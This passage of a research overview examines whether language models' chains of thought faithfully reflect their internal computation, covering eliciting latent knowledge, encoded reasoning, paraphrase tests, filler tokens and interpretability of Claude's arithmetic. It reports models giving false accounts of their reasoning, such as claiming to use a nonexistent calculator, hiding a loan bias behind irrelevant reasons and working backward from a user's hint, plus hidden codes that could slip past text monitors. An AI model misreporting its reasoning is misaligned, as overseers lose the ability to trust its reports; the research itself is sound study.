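### Writing what a person would say

Suppose the hypothesis is false and a model's concepts are alien. Its training data contains a vast number of examples of people explaining themselves, but none of anyone translating the model's own computation into English. When the model has to show its reasoning, it may be easiest to write what a person could say on the way to the same answer, and that text would read well however the model had reached the answer.

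*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines a general form of this problem. In its main example, an AI operates the machinery of a vault to protect a diamond. The AI's predictor takes camera footage and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. People choose plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief put a fake screen in front of the camera and take the diamond. The footage would look fine, but the predictor must have represented the tampering somehow to predict the footage correctly.

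The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train it on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer. This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor records what is at every position in space, for example, the translator finds the position of the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator instead takes the predicted footage and works out what a person watching it would believe. If z is the predictor's state and v(z) is the footage it predicts, then

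translator's answer = f(z)

simulator's answer = h(v(z)),

where f converts the predictor's variables into human ones and h imitates human judgement.

The two reporters give the same answers whenever the footage lets people see what happened, as it does in all the training cases, so training on the answers alone cannot distinguish them. Their answers differ when tampering leaves no visible trace, and then only the translator is right. If people mislabel some training cases, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

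Christiano and colleagues see the same ambiguity in language models. They think these models may do some of their thinking in alien ways that have no short explanation. As models improve, people may find it harder to tell whether a model is saying what it believes or only predicting what a person would write. Their main worry is a messy mismatch, where people would not recognise the model's concepts as a set of abstractions at all, rather than a tidy one, such as a model that thinks in atoms where people think in objects.

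A training penalty on complexity might select the translator, which may be simpler than the simulator. A simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. But the size of the human model is fixed, and the definitions can grow without any obvious limit as the predictor becomes larger and its concepts move further from ours, so the simulator eventually becomes the simpler of the two.

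A penalty on computing time is more promising, because a translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. The translator could still take longer than simulating a person if the predictor has, say, 10¹³ variables and the training questions are easy for the simulated person. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a well-chosen set of hard questions would give the translator a lasting advantage.

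People could also compare a reporter's answers across cases. If two thefts are nearly identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where people can see it, the reporter is probably a simulator. A more elaborate simulator could keep its answers consistent, but doing so might take more computation than translating honestly.

If the predictor shares the human concept and already has a variable for whether the diamond is in the room, translation is little more than looking it up, so penalties on complexity and time should both favour the translator over a simulator. The natural abstraction hypothesis therefore makes honest reports more likely, but it doesn't guarantee them, because a simulator would still fit the training answers equally well.

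The Alignment Research Center wants a method that works in the worst case, so a possible counterexample is enough to reject a proposed method. None of these counterexamples shows that an existing language model is a human simulator. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that the worst-case problem can be solved. According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which introduces later work on the problem, the most common way to find out what a model knows is still to ask it in some form.

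The predictor never reads the reporter's answers, but a language model reads its own chain of thought on every later pass. This weakens the case that alien models would write false accounts. If a model writes what a person would say next and then works from those words, the imitation becomes part of how it reaches its answer. For example, a model that imitates a person doing long division, line by line, and takes its answer from the last line has done long division. The text is misleading only to the extent that something else determined the answer or steered the imitation.

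In another respect, a chain of thought has the harder task. To be faithful, it has to describe how the model reached its conclusion, while the reporter only has to state a fact about the world, such as that the diamond is gone. Even a perfect translator of the predictor's beliefs might reveal nothing about how the predictor reached them.

### Four combinations

Shared concepts and faithful text can occur together or separately.

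| | Faithful text | Unfaithful text |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared concepts** | A model represents Texas as a step from Dallas to Austin and writes "Dallas is in Texas" before it answers. | A model approves a loan because the applicant is Canadian and writes irrelevant reasons. |
| **Concepts not shared** | A model finds partial products by an unfamiliar method, writes them down and adds what it wrote. | A vault's AI chooses a plan using categories people lack and writes the reasons a human guard would give. |

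The loan case comes from an experiment. The Texas case is one that Lindsey and colleagues studied, with a written sentence added. The cases in the bottom row are invented.

The multiplication case is the least obvious. Suppose a model multiplies 47 by 36 by writing that 47 × 6 = 282, that 47 × 30 = 1,410, and that the total is 1,692. Suppose also that the forward passes that produce 282 don't use any method taught in school. They might instead combine an estimate with a separate last digit, as in the addition experiment.

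An experimenter can stop the model, change 282 to 292 in the text and let it continue. If the total becomes 1,702, the model was adding the numbers in the text. The text is then accurate in showing that the model found two partial products and added them, but it doesn't show how the model found either product.

The numbers that one step passes to the next, such as 282 and 1,410, are ordinary ones that the model and its readers share. The categories that the model uses between those numbers can still be completely foreign to readers. If the model had instead passed on its results in the reserved tokens of Ramji and colleagues, the text could have contributed just as much to the answer without showing a reader how the model reached it.

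### Across steps and within a step

A chain of thought is faithful across steps if it shows correctly which earlier results each later result depends on. It is faithful within a step if it describes correctly how the model got from those earlier results to the next one. If q is the question and sᵢ is the i-th written result, the model computes

sᵢ = fᵢ(q, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁).

Faithfulness across steps concerns which of its inputs fᵢ really uses, and faithfulness within a step concerns what fᵢ does with them.

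Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, propose a way to train for the first of these. They use reinforcement learning to produce chains from which a model can predict the text that follows without seeing the rest of the context, so it has to get the answer from the chain. In the multiplication example, the model would have to produce 1,692 from its written work without looking back at 47 × 36. The written results would then matter, but the model could still find each of them by a method it never describes, and nothing in the setup itself requires its words to mean what people mean by them.

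How much the hidden part of the computation matters depends on what the reader wants to know. The multiplication chain faithfully shows which numbers the model added, but it doesn't show how the model found 282. If the model later outputs a false explanation, such as that it multiplied 6 by 7, wrote down the 2 and carried the 4, the chain becomes unfaithful at that level of detail, although its account of the final addition is still true.

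The false explanation would mislead someone trying to predict the model's errors. A pupil who forgets to carry the 4 gets 242, whereas a model that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit is more likely to get 272 or 292. But if the model writes "6 × 7 = 42" before it reaches 282, and later passes use the 42, then that line is part of the computation. Writing in more detail can therefore make a hidden process visible, but only if the model uses the detail.

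An account of a model's answer can also go beyond the run. In the exchange with eggsyntax, another participant asked what a faithful chain would look like for a model trained to always choose (A), since the model might not know about the training. eggsyntax suggested something like a remark that the first option tends to be correct. Such a remark could fairly describe what happens during the run, even though it would not explain how the model acquired the habit. A chain of thought can't reasonably be expected to report how the model was trained, but a chain that justifies (A) on the merits of the question still gives a false account of the run.

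At every level of detail, shared concepts are not enough to make a chain of thought faithful, because a model can leave out a reason that it has the words to express. Whether they are necessary depends on the level. An account of how one step leads to the next requires people to understand the results the model writes down, but the model can reach those results in ways that nobody has a name for. An account of what happens within a step has to describe the unfamiliar method itself. Ordinary words may be enough for this, as they are for the method that combines an estimate with a last digit, but the description could also be too long for anyone to read.

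Concept mismatch is therefore a bigger problem the more a model computes between written results. If the model writes only the product, 1,692, the whole multiplication is a single hidden step, and any account of the partial products would be a claim about activations that readers could not check from the text alone.

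## What the words of a chain of thought mean to the model

A reader of the multiplication example assumes that "282" still stands for 282 in the model's later steps. If the model used those digits to store some other number, the chain could make sense to the reader and contribute to the answer even though each line was false. Researchers have proposed two accounts of what written tokens mean to the model that writes them. The first predicts that they mean roughly what they mean to people, while the second allows them to mean something else.

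### Words learned from people

The first account is the natural-language prior. A model learns from human text by predicting the next word, and it predicts best if it uses words as the writers did. Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive two criteria for when people should be able to understand an intermediate result: training pushed it directly towards imitating human text or looking good to human judges, and any other training pressures were weak. Pressures that work against ordinary language do more harm than unrelated ones.

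A chain of thought from a model without reasoning training meets both criteria. A reasoning model's chain of thought meets the second less well, because reinforcement learning also rewards it for being useful to later steps.

This argument holds even without natural abstractions. Suppose a model represents animals by categories that no person would recognise. To predict what a vet writes next, it still has to use "dog" where vets do, so the training text ties the word to human usage whatever the activations look like. But the text constrains a word's use only in the kinds of cases people write about, so the model may draw the word's boundaries differently in other cases, as in the haiku example.

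The prior gives less assurance of faithfulness within a step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of text diffusion models, which repeatedly revise a whole draft instead of writing from left to right. If one draft has 8 as the answer and the next has 7, the best guess has changed, but the drafts don't show why. Chains of thought are better at showing why because models imitate how people write out their reasoning as well as the words they use. Human text also reflects things that people don't understand. For example, people publish the results of experiments that depend on physical laws nobody has worked out, and a model could learn something about those laws from the reports. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect this effect to be negligible in practice.

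### Words as stored state

Levy and colleagues describe the tokens in a chain of thought as the stored state of a computation, because only the token sequence passes from one call of the model to the next. They call this view State over Tokens. The model has to be able to use the state it writes, but the state doesn't have to be usable by anyone else.

They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, which answer many counting questions, such as how many ways there are to arrange n pairs of brackets correctly. Each number comes from the earlier ones:

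C_n = C₀·C_{n−1} + C₁·C_{n−2} + … + C_{n−1}·C₀, with C₀ = 1.

A program that adds one number per call writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, and then calculates

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42.

A second program subtracts 10 from every number it reads, does the same calculation, and adds 10 to the result before writing it down. Its record is 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. At the end it subtracts 10 from the last number and reports 42. It works as well as the first program, but a reader who took its record literally and applied the formula to 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24 would wrongly expect the next number to be 1,002.

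Even the first record leaves out the method. Levy and colleagues also imagine a program that calculates two numbers per call but writes only the second. A reader can allow for these omissions, but the added 10 is worse because the reader has no sign that anything is wrong.

The same could happen with sentences. A model's statement that it needs to reconsider its approach might store information unrelated to doubt. Levy and colleagues think real encodings are probably much more complicated than adding 10. They also concede that pretraining may favour ordinary meanings, since an elaborate code would depart from the training text and take extra computation to write and read. The two accounts therefore conflict less than they seem to, because State over Tokens describes what a transformer could do with its tokens, while the natural-language prior describes what training makes likely. Experiments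 are needed to establish how far models depart from ordinary meanings in practice.

### Rewording the reasoning

A model that relies on the ordinary meaning of its chain of thought should perform equally well when the chain is paraphrased. But paraphrasing should remove any information the model stores in stylistic choices, such as whether to use bullet points or numbered lists.

In a 2023 test, Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrasing a model's chains of thought hardly changed its accuracy. A second model reworded the beginning of each chain without seeing the question, so it was unlikely to add hints about the answer. The first model then continued from the reworded text. The researchers did not paraphrase the ending because the last steps usually state the answer. But the first model had not been trained the way reasoning models are, and that training is the pressure most likely to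 make a model use words as a code.

*Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (Roger, 2025) tested whether a reasoning model, an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, relied on a code in the wording of its chains of thought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased 10,000 of the model's correct chains on mathematics problems into a standard style. Roger then trained one copy of the base model, which had no reasoning training, on the paraphrased chains and another copy on the originals. If the originals had relied on such a code, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse, but the two copies scored almost the same on 1,500 attempts at problems from the MATH benchmark.

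Roger estimated that a code could still contribute at most about 7 percentage points of accuracy. The paraphrases surely broke at least a fifth of any link between the wording and later reasoning, so a code's full contribution could be at most five times the small gap between the copies. Written reasoning as a whole raised accuracy by more than 50 points. The estimate is rough because a little visible reasoning might provide most of those 50 points.

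Paraphrasing each paragraph while the model is still reasoning would be a more direct test. Roger tried this briefly and found that it hurt performance, but accuracy also fell by 7% when the model only had to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, without any rewording. A drop in such a test can come from an unfamiliar format, so a good score after paraphrasing is more informative than a bad one.

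Paraphrasing also can't detect a code like the one in the Catalan example. A paraphraser might turn "24" into "twenty-four", and the program could still subtract 10. Roger accepts that a code in the content would survive paraphrasing, and guesses that current models use such codes as little as they use codes in the wording. The edited chain in Lanham's television question provides some evidence for this guess, because the 6% that the model reached after the edit is correct only if the written numbers have their ordinary values.

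### Reasoning about the wrong maze

The strongest evidence that written steps can help without having their apparent meaning comes from small models that solve mazes. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. Before each path, the training data gave a record of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of

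f = g + h,

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. The record lists every cell that the algorithm considers or explores, with both numbers. A checking program can replay such a record and find any illegal operation, which is impossible for reasoning in English.

For a second group of models, the researchers shuffled the search records, so each maze had a correct path but a record from a different maze. They trained the models on two kinds of maze, winding ones without loops and cave-like ones with open areas, and also tested them on caves made by another method.

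| Training data | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Valid records among correct paths | Correct paths, new caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winding mazes, no records | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
| Winding mazes, correct records | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Winding mazes, shuffled records | 83.3% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Caves, correct records | 56.2% | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Caves, shuffled records | 89.1% | 0.0% | 95.4% |

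Models trained on shuffled records never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given, but they found correct paths at least as often as models trained on correct records, and far more often than a model trained without records. Some models trained on correct records also reached the goal after an invalid search. A single illegal operation makes a record of thousands of tokens invalid, so an invalid record may still be mostly right.

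Accuracy fell as more of the records were shuffled, then recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that a consistent form matters more than correct content. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), a related position paper from the same research group, argues that treating intermediate tokens as thoughts creates false confidence.

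*Shape of Thought* (2026) offers a different explanation for why flawed reasoning can be good training material. It proposes that text written by a model suits another model's habits better than human text does, and that a chain with errors often contains many valid steps. This may well explain the results from ordinary mathematics, but not those from the shuffled mazes, where the steps belong to another problem.

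The maze models provide little evidence about the natural-language prior, because they had none. They started from random parameters and learned from the shuffled data that the record had nothing to do with the maze. Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results with Qwen3 8B, which had learned from ordinary text, but search records are hardly ordinary text. The maze experiment does establish that tokens can be useful without having their apparent meaning, and that a model can learn this from its training data. It doesn't establish whether the tokens stored something in a private code or only allowed the model to do more computation.

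The group also continued training with the reinforcement method DeepSeek used for R1, rewarding correct paths, and the results bear on the second criterion for the prior. For the model trained on caves with correct records, accuracy on caves rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid records among its correct answers fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The model had learned the proper meaning of the records, then partly lost it when trained on answers. Rewarding answers does not always have this effect, since about 98% of the records for the winding mazes remained valid.

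### Rows of dots

Filler tokens are an extreme case of text that is useful but has no meaning. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a very small transformer to tell whether any three tuples in a list add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, (7, 5), (2, 2) and (1, 3) qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. With lists of twelve tuples, the model was right 66% of the time when it answered immediately, which is close to guessing, and 100% of the time when it first produced a row of dots.

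The dots help because the puzzle splits into parts that the model can work on simultaneously. It can add one pair of tuples at each dot and then look for a third tuple that completes the sum. Pfau and colleagues found that the model learned to do this only from examples with all the pairwise sums written out, mixed with examples that had dots instead. When later steps in the worked examples depended on earlier ones, the model almost never learned to use the dots.

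Wei and Lanham found that large models of that period gained nothing from filler, and Roger's model gained nothing from counting to 3,000 before answering. Some newer models do benefit. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3 short systems of equations to solve. One problem asked for the value of 3da − 79, given that ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21. Without written steps, the model answered 31% correctly, which rose to 61% with dots between the question and the answer. The accuracy of Kimi K2, another large open model, rose from 18% to 36%. Neither model had any special training with filler. On a simpler task, counting and the alphabet worked about as well as dots, but scrambled sequences helped less. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, could write its own filler when told not to reason in words, which raised its accuracy from 29% to 39% with dots and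 to 46% with counting.

Brauer and colleagues then examined what the models computed at the dots. When a question asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, they could read the first fact from the activations at early dots and the second from those at later dots. The sum appeared just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, both facts were usually present but the sum was missing. They also copied the activations stored at the dots for one question into a run on a similar question. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, so the model was using what it had computed at the dots.

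A row of dots is the same for every question, so the dots store nothing about the problem and are not a private code in Levy's sense. The information is in the activations at those positions, which the model could recompute from the question. Dots let a model do more computation in parallel, but they do not allow a longer series of dependent steps. Pfau and colleagues use a result from complexity theory to show that a transformer with a reasonable number of filler tokens can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which also limits its immediate answers. Written reasoning can let it solve problems outside that class.

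Ordinary words could play the same role as dots. One commenter on Roger's experiment suggested that a model might write more than it needs to because the extra positions are useful for computation. A sentence such as "Let me check this again" could then improve the answer even if the model doesn't check anything. The sentence would mislead a reader who relied on it, though the numbers around it could still have their usual meaning.

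When Brauer and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 write out its steps for solving equations, each intermediate value became readable in the activations just before the model wrote it. When the model wrote dots instead, the same values were spread over many positions, more like when it answered immediately. At least on these problems, the model seems to have computed each intermediate value that it wrote.

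### How wording changes under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on answers gives a model no reason to keep to ordinary English. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese was a mild result. OpenAI's o3 departed further from ordinary English, with phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In a 2026 debate on the forum LessWrong, under the post *The unintelligibility is ours*, participants collected evidence on how common such language is. The word "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times more often in some of the chains studied than in web text, and it was more common in answers to science questions than in tests for scheming. Excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain similar odd words, including "marinade".

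In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model from early 2026, OpenAI reports measurements by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research showing that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts. This was about 34 times the rate for GPT-5, which was 0.016%. The foreign words often made sense in their English sentences, and they were more frequent when the model was stuck in repetitive loops.

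The participants disagree about the cause. One participant, who worked on several of the studies, reports that o3's loops of repeated words came almost entirely from safety training, in which OpenAI trained the chain of thought directly. Chains from before that stage have fewer loops, but familiar terms in them still have new meanings. This participant expects this change in meaning from any long training on answers, and suspects that developers whose models write clear English have trained the chains to be readable.

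The blogger nostalgebraist, by contrast, regards o3 as an exception. Chains from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models are much closer to ordinary English than o3's, even though some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. On this view, a model that starts with readable reasoning can keep it. The first participant objects that outsiders don't know how those developers trained their models' chains. nostalgebraist replies that if every readable model can be attributed to hidden training, no observation could count against the theory.

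Evidence from Anthropic's models is inconclusive because, according to the same debate, the company trained their reasoning text directly until recently. It stopped with Claude 4.5, but the newer models still learned from the older models' chains before reinforcement learning. R1-Zero is a cleaner case, because DeepSeek rewarded only its answers and format. Its text was untidy, but nostalgebraist finds it much easier to read than o3's. So training on answers seems to make a model's wording less tidy, but this evidence doesn't show that it must produce text as strange as o3's.

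Some of the strange text reported in chains of thought has turned out to come from faults in the experiment. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found that R1, R1-Zero and the Qwen model QwQ often wrote nonsense before a coherent answer. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated the R1 test with the same code but a different company running the model. On a scale where higher scores mean less legible text, the average fell from 4.31 to 2.28. None of the new chains scored above 5, whereas 20% of the original ones had scored 7 or more.

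The new chains also led to better answers. On the questions where the original text was least legible, R1's error rate fell from 78% in the first experiment to 48% in the second. The nonsense was probably an effect of bad configuration rather than an efficient private language. Jose accepted that the original results for R1 were unreliable, but pointed out that illegible reasoning could still help a model, even if legible reasoning would help it more.

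### Shorthand and changed meanings

Odd wording doesn't make a chain of thought less faithful if a reader can turn it back into ordinary language. For example, a model might compress "the sixth Catalan number is 42" to "C5 = 42", or translate one English word into Chinese. Both changes make the chain harder to read, but a reader who knows the notation or the language can recover the full meaning. If the model writes 52 where it means 42, the chain is still easy to read, but the change in meaning makes it wrong.

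A penalty on length should encourage compression, but a word's meaning can also change without making the text shorter or the model better at its task, simply because nothing in training preserves the old meaning. *The unintelligibility is ours* predicts that developers and training will move away from strange language as long as it is less efficient than English. That argument applies to o3's loops, which waste tokens, but not to a word whose meaning has changed with no loss of efficiency.

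The two kinds of drift can happen at once. A participant who had seen o3's chains from before safety training compared them to private notes in a shorthand that had evolved until nobody else could read it. Such notes usually begin with abbreviations that a colleague could guess. Over time, a word may come to stand for a whole situation that the writer has met many times, a meaning no dictionary would give. A third possibility is that an odd word does nothing and remains because training never removed it.

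To distinguish these cases, researchers could replace the odd word with its ordinary equivalent and let the model continue, the kind of substitution that Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend. If the word was only shorthand, later steps should stay the same. If its meaning had changed, the ordinary equivalent should disrupt later steps, while a phrase that expresses the new meaning should not. If the word did nothing, deleting it should make no difference. The model would first need some light training on the altered style, so that it doesn't fail merely because the text looks unfamiliar. Researchers can use counts of how often "overshadow" appears to decide where to look, but not to determine which of the three cases applies.

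Changed meanings matter most when a model has a useful category that people have never named. Ordinary English has no word for it, so a model that needs to pass the category on to its next step might reuse an existing word. The chain of thought would then record more of the concepts the model uses than ordinary English could, but a reader who took the word in its usual sense would misunderstand it.

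## Comparing written reasoning with internal computation

If a model reuses an ordinary word for a category that has no name, a reader cannot tell from the text alone. Researchers can check by using the model's activations to trace how it reached its answer, then comparing that with what it wrote. The sum 36 + 59 is the clearest example because the calculation is short and the method the model describes is familiar.

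### Two routes to 95

To trace the calculation, Lindsey and colleagues built a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that uses 30 million features in place of the multilayer perceptrons. For a given prompt, they could then draw an attribution graph, which shows the active features and how strongly each contributes to later features and to the output. Because the graph describes this version and not the original model, they tested its main links by suppressing features in the original. To find out what a feature does in arithmetic, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated the feature.

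For 36 + 59, the graph splits into parallel paths. On one path, the features respond to approximate sizes. A feature for adding a number near 57 activates one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates "the sum is near 92". On the other path, the features respond to last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates "the sum ends in 5". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

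When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. They traced how Claude produced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as when it was given only the sum. So talking to a person had not made Claude switch to the school method.

Claude's explanation is partly right, because it did use a memorised fact about 6 and 9, as most people would. But in the graph, the tens digit comes from the estimate, not from the carried 1 that a pupil would need.

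The two methods would produce different errors if an experimenter replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 1 + 2. The school method would give 3 in the ones column with nothing to carry, so the answer would be 83. The method in the graph would give the number near 92 that ends in 3, which is 93.

Lindsey and colleagues made a similar swap while Claude was completing a journal citation. The 6 + 9 feature is also active when Claude predicts the publication year of volume 36 of *Polymer* by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When they replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This confirms that Claude uses the feature, but it doesn't show which of the two methods Claude uses, because 9 + 9 also leaves a 1 to carry.

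The same feature is active in a table of astronomical measurements, on a row where a measurement starts at minute 6 and should last 38 or 39 minutes. Nothing in the table or the citation looks like a sum. People can understand a category that covers all these cases, but they have no word or use for it.

Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to add "in its head" without such guidance. If so, Claude's account of carrying resembles the answers of the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues feared, though the error is harmless here.

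### Numbers on a clock face

A label such as "ends in 5" doesn't specify how activations represent the digit. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied this in three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which got between 77% and 98% of the addition problems right. They fed GPT-J whole numbers in order and found that parts of its activations rose and fell in cycles of 2, 5 or 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, another part grew roughly in proportion to the number.

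They therefore modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, like the hand of a clock with T marks. Adding the part that grows steadily turns the circle into a helix.

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. On the circle with ten marks, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The total is 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which points to 5. The full turn drops out, so there is nothing to carry. On the circle with a hundred marks, the total points to 95, but each unit is only 3.6 degrees, so a small error gives a neighbouring number. The ten-mark circle is therefore good for finding the last digit and the hundred-mark circle for finding the approximate size, much like the two paths in Claude.

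Kantamneni and Tegmark trace this "Clock" algorithm to work by Nanda and colleagues in 2023 on one-layer transformers that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value, as hours do on a clock. Another group found that some such transformers use a different method, named "Pizza", so even tiny networks don't all learn the same procedure. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for both numbers to the last position. Layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for the sum, and later layers convert that helix into the answer.

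Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by patching the fitted helix for the right first number into a run with the wrong first number and measuring how much the right answer's score rose. For comparison, they also patched in the whole activation and, separately, a simplified version that kept only the directions along which activations vary most.

| Task | Whole activation | Directions of most variation | Helix |
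|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Whether a is odd or even | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix has most of the effect of the whole activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the result isn't merely due to having enough terms to fit anything. The helix does worse on rounded division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation, where the model may be using some further, unidentified structure.

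The circles represent familiar properties in an unfamiliar form. A circle with two marks separates odd from even numbers, and a circle with ten marks gives the last digit. Anyone who can read a clock could follow an accurate description of the method, so a lack of words for it does not explain why Claude's description was false.

### Genuine, invented and backward reasoning

Claude explained its addition only after it had answered, but Lindsey and colleagues also traced three cases in which it wrote its reasoning first. In one, it needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that Claude got the 8 in 0.8 from features for the square root of 64, so the step it wrote matched its internal computation.

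In another problem, Claude needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. They could not rule out a calculation that their method missed, such as one that favoured digits common in cosines.

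In the third case, Claude had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and then multiplied it by 5. The graph shows that Claude got 0.8 by working backward, using the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 to infer that the cosine should be 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Claude became less likely to write 0.8.

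This chain is unfaithful across steps because it presents 4 as a result of 0.8, when Claude had calculated 0.8 from 4. The chain uses only ordinary human concepts, and Claude could easily have written "4 divided by 5".

The researchers then changed the answer that the user suggested. In the cosine problem, Claude's reasoning ended at the suggested number each time. In the square root problem, it always calculated 8, despite some second-guessing. This check doesn't require access to the activations. The graph also shows how the hint reached the text, but not why Claude relied on the hint at all, because the method takes the model's attention patterns as given. The researchers also had a clear idea of what they would find, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the method would detect an unexpected reason.

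An explanation that comes after the answer can still be accurate. In a medical example, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and Claude has to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active before it answered, although the word was not in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. When Claude explained its original choice, it named preeclampsia as the reason, which matches the features that influenced its answer. The explanation may have been accurate because medical texts spell out this kind of reasoning, so imitating the text and solving the problem use the same steps.

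Even an accurate account leaves a lot out. On the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph has one path from Dallas to Austin through Texas and another that is direct. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel paths for almost every prompt they examined, and concluded that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the computation faithfully. A chain of thought can't include that much detail, but it could still have put the 4 before the 0.8.

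### Answers that come before the reasoning

Claude sometimes plans the end of a line of verse before it begins the line. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, and suppressing the "rabbit" features made Claude write a line ending in "habit". If a model can hold a planned rhyme in its activations while it writes a line, it could also hold a planned conclusion there while it writes an argument.

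Attribution graphs are too laborious for testing this on long chains of thought. According to Anthropic, a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. Probes are much cheaper. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes one for yes-or-no questions. It takes the model's activation x at the colon after "Let's think step by step", just before the reasoning starts. If μ_yes is the average activation on training questions that the model goes on to answer with yes, and μ_no the average for no, then

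w = μ_yes − μ_no,

and the score for a new question is the cosine similarity between x and w. If high scores go with later answers of yes, the answer was predictable before the model wrote a word. The experiment also randomises which answer is option (A), so that the probe can't simply detect a preference for a letter.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares three ways of identifying a model's answer partway through its chain of thought. A probe reads the activations, a forced answer makes the model stop and respond, and a monitor reads only the text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor could not identify the answer until later. On harder questions, the monitor lagged less behind the probe. This agrees with Lanham and colleagues' finding that models depend less on written steps when a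 task is easy.

A probe shows only that the activations contain information about the answer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use that information. They predicted from the activations whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, in some cases before its first reasoning token. They then shifted the activations along the direction for that decision. This reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the chain of thought often justified the decision the researchers had induced instead of arguing against it.

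The wide range suggests that some decisions are much more settled than others, and *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a case in which reasoning seems to produce the model's decision about whether to intervene. The study scores each probe by the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Before the reasoning, a probe scored 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 for a predictor that used only the text. The score stayed low through most of the reasoning, rose sharply near the end, and was 0.976 afterward. For a classifier that decided without reasoning, a probe at the same early position scored 0.997.

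The text-only predictor is an important control because, without it, a good early score might mean only that some questions make one answer likely. The model could still need its chain to reach that answer. Even when a model has the answer early, its written steps can be correct. If it recalls an answer and then writes a valid derivation, the derivation misleads readers about how the model got there, but they can still check it.

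### Shared concepts in the chain and the answer

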